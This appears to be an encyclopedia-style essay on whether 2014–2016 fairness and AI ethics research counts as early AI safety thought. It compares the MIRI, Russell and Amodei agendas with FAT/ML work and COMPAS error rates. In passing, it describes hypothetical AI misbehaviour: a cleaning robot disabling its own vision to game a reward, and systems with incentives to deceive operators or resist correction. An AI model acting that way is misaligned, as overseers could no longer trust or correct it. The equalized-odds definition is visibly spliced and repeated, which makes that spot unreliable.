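# Whether the fairness and AI ethics research of 2014–2016 counts as early AI safety thought

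## The documents and communities of 2014–2016

Between 2014 and 2016, researchers in several communities described what could go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI) and what work might prevent it. Some wrote about future systems more capable than people, which might pursue goals that nobody intended. Others studied whether systems already in use, such as the statistical models behind lending, hiring, advertising and policing, discriminated against people or exposed their private data. Later accounts tend to separate these two lines of work. For example, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) treats AI safety and fair machine learning as distinct subfields of AI research.

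The term "AI safety" has no settled scope. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) remarked that people in public discussion often used it to mean reducing the risk of accidents, that is, unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design of an AI system. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) defined it as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They reserved "AI ethics" for research on harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions.

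Critics often say that early AI safety thought missed bias, misuse and harm to society, but their targets differ. When Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote in *Nature* of "a major blind spot in thinking about AI", they meant AI research at large. They argued that hospitals and courts already used autonomous systems, yet researchers had no agreed methods for assessing the lasting effects on human populations. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2023) analysed real incidents and judged that the vocabulary of accidents captured a range of the problems but needed a wider "socio-technical" framing, which includes the people and institutions around a system as well as the software. Silva and Oduro criticise the AI safety movement itself. In their account, its researchers treat catastrophic misuse as their business but leave racism and other discrimination to ethics and fairness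 research, a division they trace to the movement's intellectual roots. Their criticism therefore omits the common charge that AI safety missed misuse. Their count of papers covers 2020 to 2025, so it is no direct evidence about 2014.

A small experiment shows how much depends on the works that one reads. At a workshop in Montreal in December 2014, Michael Tschantz presented research that he had done with Anupam Datta on Google's advertising. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil described it in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe. Datta and Tschantz had simulated users who differed only in gender, and the "men" saw far more advertisements connected with jobs paying over $200,000. (The advertisements mostly sold coaching, and O'Neil noted that the advertisers, not Google, might have chosen to target men.)

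Whether early AI safety thought dealt with discrimination depends on which texts and events count as part of it, so readers can agree on what every text says and still answer differently. The research agenda that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released eleven days after the Montreal workshop does not include discrimination among its six topics. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, has one line on how to keep machine learning systems from discriminating, with six references, in a list of related problems. Discrimination was a main topic of the Montreal workshop.

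### Four research agendas

Four papers usually stand for the first AI safety agendas.

The earliest of these documents is *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to start the theoretical work that would make it easier to build an aligned smarter-than-human system, meaning one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Their topics include how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, and how to design it so that it accepts correction from its makers. They relied heavily on *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that outstrip human intelligence. In a July 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview*, MIRI announced a new title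 for the paper, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", to distinguish it from a second agenda then in preparation.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) has a much wider scope. It gives examples of research that would help society gain from AI and avoid its pitfalls, on topics ranging from unemployment and the liability of carmakers to autonomous weapons, software verification and the control of future systems with broad, humanlike abilities. The three drafted the article with input from people who had attended a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and it became the basis of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded. More than 8,000 people have signed the letter, including Bostrom, Soares and Fallenstein, but also Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun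 and much of the leadership of academic AI, so a signature is weak evidence of which community a person belonged to.

Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in June 2016. They wanted safety problems that researchers could test on existing machine learning systems. Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which might switch off its own vision if its designers reward it for seeing no mess, or knock over a vase if they reward only speed. They drew five research problems from such cases, including how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort and how to keep it from experimenting in dangerous ways.

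The last of the four, also from MIRI, is *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues surveyed eight research areas concerned with keeping increasingly capable learning systems aligned with their operators' interests. They noted a fair amount of overlap with Amodei and colleagues, and referred readers who wanted a more general overview to Russell and colleagues.

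This grouping predates later critics' use of it. In a survey of the field last edited on 2 January 2017, Mallah (2017) acknowledged borrowing heavily from exactly these four papers. The papers differ, however, in how close they are to the existential-risk community, here meaning the researchers, institutes and funders of the period whose main concern was that advanced AI could destroy humanity or its future. MIRI clearly belonged to it. Amodei and colleagues placed MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in a "futurist community", one of several neighbouring groups that they described from outside, and contrasted that community's work with their own empirical focus.

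### The first FAT/ML workshop

The first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) took place in Montreal on 12 December 2014. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised it at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine learning conference.

The workshop was prompted by a government review of "big data", the collection and analysis of very large amounts of information about people. President Obama had called for the 90-day review at the start of 2014. *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (Hardt and Barocas, 2014), the workshop's announcement, quoted several of its conclusions. The reviewers concluded that big data could harm society in ways beyond privacy. Decisions informed by it could have discriminatory effects even where nobody intended to discriminate, and could further burden disadvantaged groups. The reviewers also feared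 for people's autonomy in an "opaque decision-making environment", and they recommended more technical expertise to stop discrimination and more research into how automated decisions might encode it.

Hardt and Barocas presented the workshop as an answer to that call. They named commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing as areas where machine learning played a growing part in decisions of consequence. They regarded fairness, accountability and transparency partly as constraints on the use of machine learning and partly as problems open to new computational solutions, and the questions that they put to the field were technical ones:

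- How can a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) stay accurate without discriminatory bias, and which formal definitions of fairness mean anything?
- How can designers make a classifier both expressive and easy to interpret?
- Will it remain accurate once the public can inspect the statistical signal on which it relies?
- Are there practical ways to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy?

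They also wanted participants to understand the legal and moral issues, survey the existing computer science and assess the available solutions.

The programme mixed disciplines from the start. Hannah Wallach, who later published her talk as *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, proposed that social scientists work alongside machine learning specialists. Sorelle Friedler spoke about removing information about race from data when other attributes, such as postcode, still reveal it. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll described a system of encrypted records that could prove that an institution had applied the same algorithm to everyone. David Robinson and Harlan Yu reported on their work with policy makers and civil rights groups in Washington. This account comes from O'Neil, who was enthusiastic about the event and sat on its closing panel, but missed the first two talks because of cancelled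 flights. She wrote that when she had left her job in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else was thinking about them, as far as she knew.

According to *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a "trickle of papers" on the subject had appeared every year since at least 2008, but it grew into a major subfield only in the two years before 2018. Benthall recounts in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* that a full conference called FAT\* opened in New York in February 2018, building on FAT/ML and several similar workshops.

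### Machine ethics and privacy research

Machine ethics is research on building machines that reason or act by moral standards, and it typically concerns the machine's own choices. Russell and colleagues, under the heading "Machine Ethics", ask how a self-driving car should weigh a small probability of injuring a person against the near certainty of costly damage to property. They also cite Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who argued in 2008 that the computing time an ethical theory requires is a serious consideration in choosing one for a machine, because a car in an emergency has little time to compute a decision. The 2015 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas, a major AI conference, included the first International Workshop on AI and Ethics. Soares and Fallenstein cite a paper by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute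 that was accepted at the workshop, so the machine ethics and AI safety communities evidently had some contact.

Privacy research in machine learning is older than any of the four agendas; Russell and colleagues cite work from 2000. The agendas raise two different privacy concerns. Amodei and colleagues ask how to apply machine learning to sensitive data, such as medical records, while protecting the people it describes. Russell and colleagues ask how far the right to privacy should limit the use of AI for surveillance through camera footage, telephone calls and emails. A method that protects medical records may do nothing to limit surveillance, so a claim that an author "covered privacy" needs to specify which concern is meant.

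### Corpus, inclusion rule, omission and blind spot

Any verdict about what a field missed rests on a particular set of writings, the *corpus*. Critics always select the corpus by some *inclusion rule*, though they seldom state it. The rule "papers by staff of MIRI" includes two of the four agendas in full. The rule "papers on how AI systems might harm people" includes all four, along with most of what the speakers presented in Montreal.

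An *omission* is a problem that a corpus does not address, whether its authors never name it or name it and leave it to others. Soares and Fallenstein, for example, call techniques for verifying programs "absolutely crucial" but leave them out, mainly because an active community was already working on them.

A *blind spot* is, more narrowly, an omission that the authors did not notice. Soares and Fallenstein named the problem of verification, so it was not a blind spot for them. A single sentence naming a problem shows that the authors knew it existed, though they may still have misjudged its importance. Silence is much weaker evidence of a blind spot, because people leave out things that they know well. A critic also needs some sign that the authors were unaware, for instance from their other writings. Crawford and Calo used the phrase more loosely, for a gap in knowledge that researchers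 ought to fill.

An omission is harder to establish for a community than for a document. A reader can check a document by reading it to the end. For a community, the critic has to decide who the members were and check whether one supplied what another left out. The strongest claim is that all research of the time omitted something, and a single counterexample can refute it. The FAT/ML workshop refutes the claim that nobody in 2014 was studying discrimination by algorithms, but not Crawford and Calo's complaint that no *agreed* methods existed for assessing social effects. They mentioned the workshops as a promising sign, but a few workshops could not have produced agreed methods.

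### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2014 | President Obama calls for a review of big data; the report, later that year, warns of unintended discrimination |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 12 December 2014 | Hardt and Barocas hold the first FAT/ML workshop in Montreal |
| 23 December 2014 | MIRI releases the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein |
| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter; the AAAI conference hosts the first International Workshop on AI and Ethics |
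| 31 December 2015 | *AI Magazine* publishes the article by Russell and colleagues |
| May 2016 | The news organisation ProPublica reports that software for predicting reoffending wrongly flags black defendants almost twice as often as white ones |
| May–July 2016 | The White House holds four workshops on the future of AI |
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
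| July 2016 | MIRI announces its second agenda, the work of Taylor and colleagues |
| September 2016 | Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and other companies form the Partnership on AI to develop shared standards |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes its report on AI; Crawford and Calo publish their article in the same week |
| November 2016 | FAT/ML meets in New York |

Nobody could expect Soares and Fallenstein to respond to talks given eleven days before their agenda came out. But they could have drawn on the White House review, which was already public, and on at least six years of published fairness research. Amodei and colleagues, writing eighteen months after the first workshop, had more to draw on.

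## What the safety agendas said about their own scope

All four agendas acknowledge that they left topics out. Russell and colleagues warned, in a version dated 23 January 2015, that their examples "should by no means be construed as an exhaustive list", and they kept the warning in the published article. Taylor and colleagues gave a similar warning about their eight topics. Soares and Fallenstein explained in their closing discussion why they had chosen their six topics and not others. Amodei and colleagues listed six related problems that they would not cover.

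A general disclaimer proves little because it does not identify what is missing. It matters more whether the writers named a particular problem and whether they asked anyone to work on it.

A fifth text is Steinhardt (2015), *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, in which he set out his own view of AI risk while a doctoral student in machine learning. A year later he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Amodei and colleagues credit the essay as an inspiration for parts of that paper. Steinhardt explained more openly than the others why he passed over smaller harms.

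### What counts as an accident

Amodei and colleagues began with the concerns that progress in AI had raised about privacy, security, fairness, economic and military effects, and the long-term implications of powerful AI. They wrote that they "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but would discuss "another class of problem", which was accidents. They gave no reason for choosing accidents over fairness or privacy.

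*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argued at more length for a different boundary, between its approach and talk of superintelligence, because extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. Olah made the same complaint when he announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). He wrote that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and that he wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. The paper therefore set its limits mainly to distinguish itself from the futurists. Nothing in its introduction suggests that fairness research was speculative or unimportant.

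Their fuller definition of an accident starts from a designer who has some task in mind. The designer builds and deploys a system for that task, and the system produces "harmful and unexpected results". They then sort accidents by where the design went wrong:

- The designer chose the wrong objective, so that the system would do harm even if it learned perfectly from unlimited data. The office robot that breaks a vase because its reward covers only speed is a case of this.
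- The designer has the right objective, or can at least consult a person about it, but checking costs too much to do often. The system extrapolates badly from the few checks that it gets.
- The objective is right, but the system decides badly because its training data were too few or poorly chosen, or because its model is too simple.

Unintended discrimination fits this scheme better than the introduction implies. Suppose a company trains a program to pick the applicants its managers would have hired, and those managers used to reject women. The better the program learns, the more consistently it rejects women, and more data of the same sort will not help. This exactly fits the definition of a wrong objective. Suppose instead that the company's records contain too few women for the program to judge them accurately. Then the training data are at fault. In both cases the designer wanted good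 employees and caused harm without intending to.

Deliberate discrimination falls outside the definition because the designer wants the result. Discrimination that a designer foresees and tolerates probably does too, because the result is no longer unexpected. But the definition could cover the unintended discrimination that the White House review had described. Amodei and colleagues came close to acknowledging this when they wrote that many of the related problems overlap with accidents.

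One experiment that Amodei and colleagues propose comes even closer to fairness research. In the section on distributional shift, where a system meets inputs unlike its training data, they suggest building a speech recogniser that stays well calibrated on noisy and accented speech, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. They note that systems of the time did badly on such speech when trained on small datasets, and were usually overconfident in their wrong transcriptions. A recogniser that fails people with an accent harms an identifiable group, and a fairness researcher might have proposed the same experiment. Amodei and colleagues treat an accent as they treat background noise, as a change in the input. They do not discuss whom the errors affect, and they cite none of their fairness references in that section.

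"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that systems that only give people a recommendation, such as speech recognition, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a system in direct control of an industrial process can do damage that people cannot correct in time. The wording allows for exceptions. But the software for predicting reoffending that ProPublica had examined a month before the paper appeared also gave people a score and left the decision to them. Someone who expects harm chiefly from machines that act on their own will tend to treat such software as a low priority.

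### Discrimination and privacy

The paper lists the six related problems near the end, in a section on related efforts, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". Amodei and colleagues explained that a thorough overview was beyond the paper's scope, so they gave each problem one question and some references.

- Privacy: how to apply machine learning to sensitive data. They cite a survey by Ji, Lipton and Elkan (2014) of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what published results can reveal about any one person, and a paper by Abadi and colleagues (2016) that applies it to deep learning.
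- Fairness: how to keep machine learning systems from discriminating. The references are to Pedreshi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), Dwork and colleagues (2012), Zemel and colleagues (2013), Adebayo, Kagal and Pentland (2015), Zafar and colleagues (2015), and Ajunwa and colleagues (2016), who wrote about hiring.
- Security: what an adversary can do to a machine learning system. Six papers range from an overview by Barreno and colleagues (2010) to work on corrupting a system's training data and on images that fool neural networks.
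- Abuse: how to prevent people from using machine learning to attack or harm others. The only reference is an open letter of 2015 on autonomous weapons, with more than 20,000 signatures.
- Transparency: how to understand what complicated systems are doing. All four references concern ways to visualise what neural networks have learned.
- Policy: how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences. They cite Brynjolfsson and McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age* (2014), two studies of the jobs at risk from automation, and an article by Ryan Calo on open robotics.

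Research on these topics, they added, had "both urgency and great promise".

The fairness references are more than token. They span eight years, starting in the field's early days, and whoever compiled them knew the literature or had asked someone who did. But they are six of the paper's 170 references, and the paper doesn't describe their contents.

Some of the research that Amodei and colleagues listed for the six problems was their own. Olah wrote or co-wrote two of the four works on transparency, and Steinhardt co-wrote one of the security papers. The works on fairness and privacy were all by other people.

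Russell and colleagues do not mention algorithmic discrimination, although their agenda is the broadest. They come nearest in a passage on automation, where they wrote that growing inequality of income "may fall disproportionately along lines of race, class, and gender" and that research anticipating the effects could be useful. Their concern there is who loses work and wages, which is a separate problem from biased hiring programs. Machines could replace jobs held mostly by one group even if hiring programs treated every applicant alike, and a biased hiring program does harm even where no job disappears. Russell and colleagues therefore had unequal effects on social groups in mind but did not connect them with the decisions of an algorithm.

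"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" does not discuss discrimination, although its framework had room for it. The paper lists finance, insurance and actuarial work as markets that AI could disrupt by predicting how people behave, but does not discuss whom such predictions might disadvantage. Its section on "validity" is about how to ensure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted consequences. The example given is a robot vacuum cleaner, told to collect as much dirt as possible, that keeps dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. A lending model that meets its accuracy target while rejecting sound borrowers from one district would have illustrated the same problem. The paper also treats what counts as good behaviour in each field of application as an ethical question.

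Privacy, by contrast, is among the priorities that Russell and colleagues recommend to researchers, though they give it only three sentences. Besides the question about surveillance, they ask how risks to privacy will interact with cybersecurity and cyberwarfare, and they say that society's gains from AI and big data depend partly on protecting privacy.

Ryan Calo, one of the critics of these agendas, had commented on at least one of them before he and Crawford published their criticism in 2016. Russell and colleagues thank him for his feedback and cite his proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission.

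Soares and Fallenstein use the word "fairness" in their agenda. They list it with compassion and conservatism as human motives that an artificial agent would not have by default, and use this to explain why such an agent might not share resources with people. A keyword search for "fairness" would therefore find this agenda, although the agenda covers neither discrimination by algorithms nor privacy.

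### Misuse

Amodei and colleagues separate security from abuse in a footnote. In a security problem, an adversary attacks a legitimate machine learning system, as when a criminal tries to fool a face recognition system. In abuse, the adversary controls the system and uses it to attack, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" program to break into a website. What critics call misuse is abuse in this sense, so a writer who discusses attacks on machine learning at length may not address misuse. The paper has six references on security and one on abuse, which is about weapons, not hacking.

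A single event can involve both a security weakness and misuse. Steinhardt imagined attackers taking over large numbers of internet-connected cars and using them as weapons. The attackers would exploit a weakness in the cars' security to seize them, then misuse them by driving them at people. Better security would help against both problems, but a ban on weapons would not fix the weakness.

His list of five ways in which advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe begins with cyber-attacks and autonomous weapons. He thought a small group with AI tools could mount a cyber-attack that nobody detected in advance. The tools would spread easily, since AI, unlike nuclear fission, requires no particular raw material. A group with few computers could hijack other people's, and the largest network of hijacked machines up to then had spanned 30 million. He also feared that terrorists and governments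 could build small drones that are cheap and hard to detect. The other three dangers are mass unemployment, a growing reliance on systems too opaque for people to understand or correct, and a capable system that pursues too narrow a goal. Only the last is the kind of danger that people usually associate with the existential-risk community.

Russell and colleagues also propose research on misuse. They ask whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, whether anyone could enforce a ban or define autonomy precisely enough to write one, and how to keep particular people responsible for what the weapons do. They also ask whether such weapons would become the tool of choice for "oppressors or terrorists". On security, they expect attackers to use machine learning, and they cite cyber-attacks between states and private actors as a reason to research prevention. Both 2015 documents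 therefore address misuse, contrary to the claim that early AI safety thought missed it.

Soares and Fallenstein, writing for MIRI, warn that people with total control over a superintelligent system would hold unprecedented power, and say that designers should consider systems that act in the interest of all humanity or perhaps all sentient life. They then "largely leave the philosophical questions aside", arguing in a footnote that designers will need a way for a system to learn values no matter whose values it ought to follow. This is a sound argument about the order of work, but it does not show that the work is neutral between good and bad users, since a tyrant could also use a reliable method for making a system do what its operators want.

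Taylor and colleagues' guiding question has the same difficulty. It asks how to align increasingly autonomous systems with "the interests of the operators", and a system that fully met this standard would serve a malicious operator as well as any other. They do say that future systems should pose no risks to society at large, but their eight topics concern the gap between what operators want and what a system does. These topics include how a system can notice that its training data leave a question open, avoid large side effects, and lack any incentive to deceive its operators. None of the eight concerns operators who want something harmful.

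### Economic harm

Russell and colleagues put economic effects first among their short-term priorities and discuss them in more detail than any other social question. They want forecasts of which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and how this will affect the wages of less skilled workers, creative professionals and information workers. They also want studies of possible remedies, including retraining, labour-intensive public works, changes to taxes and the minimum wage, and a basic income. They doubt that output per head measures welfare well in a highly automated economy. They note that unemployment is tied to unhappiness and isolation in ways that leisure is not, and ask which policies could break the link.

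Steinhardt argues that if AI automated many jobs quickly, governments might be unable to plan or carry out a response, and a spike in unemployment could reduce social stability worldwide. He calls for research to forecast this and find useful policies to address it, partly in collaboration with economists. Amodei and colleagues touch on job automation only through the line on policy in their list, and neither MIRI agenda lists it as a topic.

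The article by Russell and colleagues also has a long-term half, on systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Its four headings, verification, validity, security and control, repeat the technical headings of the short-term half, but it drops economics, law, privacy and professional ethics. This arrangement suggests, perhaps unintentionally, that the social problems belong to the near future and that the distant future poses mainly technical ones. Yet the questions about wages and surveillance would become larger if a system could do most cognitive work.

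### Stated reasons for a narrow scope

Soares and Fallenstein give the most explicit account of how they chose their topics. Each topic had to be tractable, with concrete open problems on which people could make progress immediately. It also had to be uncrowded, meaning not already heavily researched, and focused, meaning useful for designing aligned systems in particular and not just intelligent ones.

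The last test was that people could not safely delegate the problem to machines. Soares and Fallenstein expected systems smarter than people to do much of the later research. Such a system would have an incentive to improve computer vision, because that would make it more effective. But if a system had an incentive to deceive its makers, they could not trust it to work out how to remove that incentive, so people have to solve that problem first. The renamed edition of the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), moved all four tests from the end of the document to its opening section.

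Soares and Fallenstein did not apply the tests to discrimination, so how it would have fared is an inference. Fairness research in 2014 had plenty of concrete open problems. Few people worked on them, as O'Neil had found when she took up these questions. The research would have failed the test of focus, since a fair lending model does little specifically to help align a superintelligence. Delegation is harder to judge. A trustworthy machine could presumably help to design fair classifiers, but Soares and Fallenstein warn against delegating a task before people understand exactly what it is, and in 2014 researchers were still asking which definitions of fairness meant anything.

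Soares and Fallenstein applied the tests only after they had fixed their subject. They began from three challenges for a superintelligent system: making it pursue its goals reliably, specifying beneficial goals, and having it accept correction. Discrimination by a lending model was already outside that subject. This weakens a common defence, that safety researchers left fairness alone because others were handling it. Soares and Fallenstein gave that reason for leaving out program verification, but neither they nor Amodei and colleagues gave it for fairness.

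Steinhardt explains his choice by the size of the harm. He asks whether AI deserves more precautions than ordinary engineering provides, and to justify them he considers only risks that could materially affect a large fraction of the earth's population. A system that "harms a few people" would create a legal liability but perhaps no case for a major effort. He does not discuss harms between these two sizes, which include much of what the fairness researchers studied. For example, a biased scoring system that lenders or courts use across a whole country could wrong hundreds of thousands of people.

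But his threshold applies only to extra precautions. In the other half of the essay, he argues that machine learning lacks the ordinary care that engineers take when they build a bridge. Its models are opaque and break when conditions change. He cites a program for recognising names in text whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on another that looked similar. Smaller harms matter in this part of his argument, so discrimination would have been another good example, but he does not mention it.

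MIRI's staff thought the agendas differed in method but little in subject. In a post of 27 July 2016, MIRI described its first agenda as starting with the least understood long-term problems and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as starting with the long-term problems "most applicable to systems today". Olah, too, called the paper's five problems "forward thinking". If that is right, Amodei and colleagues focused on present-day systems because they could run experiments on them, and did not select the problems based on the harms those systems were already doing. But in the paper itself, they expected their work to be useful against a broad variety of risks, "both short- and long-term".

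### Coverage, and what a one-line mention proves

The table marks a problem as *set* if the writers asked others to research it, *named* if they only mentioned it, and *absent* if they did neither. The markings for the two MIRI agendas are based on their research topics and their remarks about scope.

| Document | Bias | Privacy | Misuse | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein (2014) | absent | absent | named | absent |
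| Russell and colleagues (2015) | absent | set | set | set |
| Steinhardt (2015) | absent | absent | set | set |
| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | named | named | named | named |
| Taylor and colleagues (2016) | absent | absent | absent | absent |

Bias is the only column without a "set". The markings depend on the rule, though, especially in the row for Amodei and colleagues. They phrased their related problems as research questions and called the research urgent, so a lenient reader could mark the whole row as "set". Russell and colleagues gave privacy only two more sentences, but they included it among the priorities their article was written to present. Amodei and colleagues put it in a list of topics their paper does not cover.

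The one line on fairness, with its six references, fully rebuts the charge that Amodei and colleagues were unaware of discrimination by machine learning systems, but not the charge that they set nobody to work on it. They give each of the five accident problems its own section, with possible approaches and experiments, while fairness gets a question and a string of citations.

Their defenders can reply that no paper has to cover everything, and that a brief mention is the right treatment for a problem with its own specialists. This reply has some force, since Soares and Fallenstein were just as brief about program verification, which they thought crucial. But those two explained why they were leaving it to others, while Amodei and colleagues called fairness work urgent without giving a similar explanation.

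A harder charge is that the writers misjudged how discrimination relates to safety. The paper contains evidence on both sides. The heading over the list puts fairness among problems "in Safety", but the introduction assigns it to a different class from accidents. None of the paper's five problems draws on the fairness research it names. The section on distributional shift was the natural place to use that research, since it discusses poorly chosen training data and accented speakers.

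Readers can also easily overlook a topic that a paper mentions but does not develop. In the same July 2016 post, MIRI published a chart matching topics across its own two agendas and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The chart has fourteen entries, sorted into work on high reliability and work on error tolerance. It includes all five accident problems from "Concrete Problems" but none of the six related problems that Amodei and colleagues had listed in the paper a month earlier.

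## Fairness and privacy research in machine learning

Amodei and colleagues cited six works on fairness and two on privacy without describing them, so their paper doesn't show how close that research came to their own subject. Part of the fairness research of the period closely fits their definition of an accident, but another part starts from the premise that the designer should not be trusted.

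Some of this research came out after all four agendas, including three well-known papers from September and October 2016 on error rates and on conflicts between measures of fairness. Other work was available earlier. The main theory of individual fairness dates from 2011, and ProPublica published its study of the COMPAS risk score in May 2016.

### Individual fairness

Withholding a protected attribute, such as race or sex, from a program often fails to stop it from discriminating, because other data reveal the attribute. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues cited a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting his own stated preference from the data would almost certainly not have hidden it.

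Another simple rule is statistical parity, which requires the people who get a given outcome to have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. Dwork and colleagues showed that a firm could obey this rule and still treat people unfairly. A bank might lend to the best applicants from one group and to random applicants from another. The percentages would match, but the random applicants would default more often, and the bank could then hold those defaults against their whole group.

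Dwork and colleagues started from a different principle, that similar people should get similar treatment. In their framework, a classifier M assigns each person x a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, M(x). A metric d(x, y) measures how much two people differ for the task at hand, from 0 (alike) to 1 (very different). The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

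where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Suppose two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the bank approves one of them with probability 0.8. It must then approve the other with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. The classifier has to use chance, because a fixed cut-off would accept one of two nearly identical applicants and reject the other.

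Within this limit, the firm can pursue its own interests. Dwork and colleagues wrote the task as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The program minimises the firm's expected loss while meeting the condition for every pair. A solution always exists because giving everyone the same odds satisfies the condition.

"Fairness Through Awareness" took its running example from the *Wall Street Journal*. A tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 groups, such as "White Picket Fences", and the lender Capital One used the groups to decide which credit cards to show. This risked steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit. The paper proposed that the network hold the data and sort people fairly, while the lender could only state its preferences.

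The framework depends on a similarity metric, which Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would typically impose or a civil rights organisation propose. They expected the metric to be public and open to revision, but admitted that justifying access to it was among the hardest parts of their framework. Seven years later, *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* still called this a serious obstacle, because agreeing on a metric seems to require solving a difficult fairness problem first. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) offered a partial remedy that needs only a small number of random samples from the metric, but its guarantee is weaker because it promises similar treatment for similar groups of people rather than similar individuals.

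### Equality of opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, avoided the metric by comparing predictions with what actually happened. Let Y be the true outcome, with Y = 1 for a borrower who repays. Let Ŷ be the prediction, with Ŷ = 1 for a loan, and let A be the protected attribute, 0 or 1. A predictor satisfies *equalized odds* if

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (2016) defines a fairness criterion called equalized odds. A binary classifier meets it if its true positive rate and its false positive rate are each the same for both groups. Formally, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1, where Ŷ is the prediction, A is group membership and Y is the true outcome.

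In other words, people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in both groups, and people who would default also have the same chance in both groups. *Equal opportunity* is a weaker condition that requires this only for people who would repay.

Equal opportunity allows groups to have different approval rates, unlike statistical parity, which Hardt and colleagues call demographic parity. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 in the other. A lender with perfect foresight would make 80 loans to the first group and 50 to the second. Every decision would be correct and equal opportunity would be satisfied, but parity would be violated. Equal opportunity requires a lender with imperfect foresight to approve the same share of the applicants who would repay in each group. If it approves 72 of the 80 in the first group, or 90%, it must approve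 45 of the 50 in the second.

Hardt and colleagues enforce the condition after training, so the lender can keep its existing model. For a yes-or-no predictor, they choose four probabilities of a final "yes", one for each combination of original answer and group. A linear program finds the four that minimise the lender's expected loss while equalising error rates across groups. A lender whose model predicts badly for one group will typically have to accept worse predictions for the other, so it has a reason to collect better data on the neglected group.

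They proved that the method has a limit. It uses only the joint statistics of Y, Ŷ and A, and two situations that most people would judge differently can produce identical statistics, so no test of this kind can tell the two situations apart. The method also takes the recorded outcome Y as the truth, which is a doubtful assumption in criminal justice.

### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by Northpointe, that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) explained how they tested it. They used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 people whom the county had assessed before trial, because it mainly used the score to decide on pretrial release.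 They then matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

The comparison of errors used two years of records on 7,214 people and counted medium and high scores (5 to 10) as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
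| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher scores followed by a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have had a low score. When the reporters counted only high scores, the gap in false positives widened to three to one.

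Critics of the study instead compared defendants with the same COMPAS score, who had about the same chance of a new arrest whatever their race, as the last row of the table suggests. A judge who sees a 7 therefore has no reason to read it differently for black and white defendants. Both sides had correct figures, and the papers of that autumn explained how this was possible.

### Why the measures conflict

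Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reduced the dispute to one equation:

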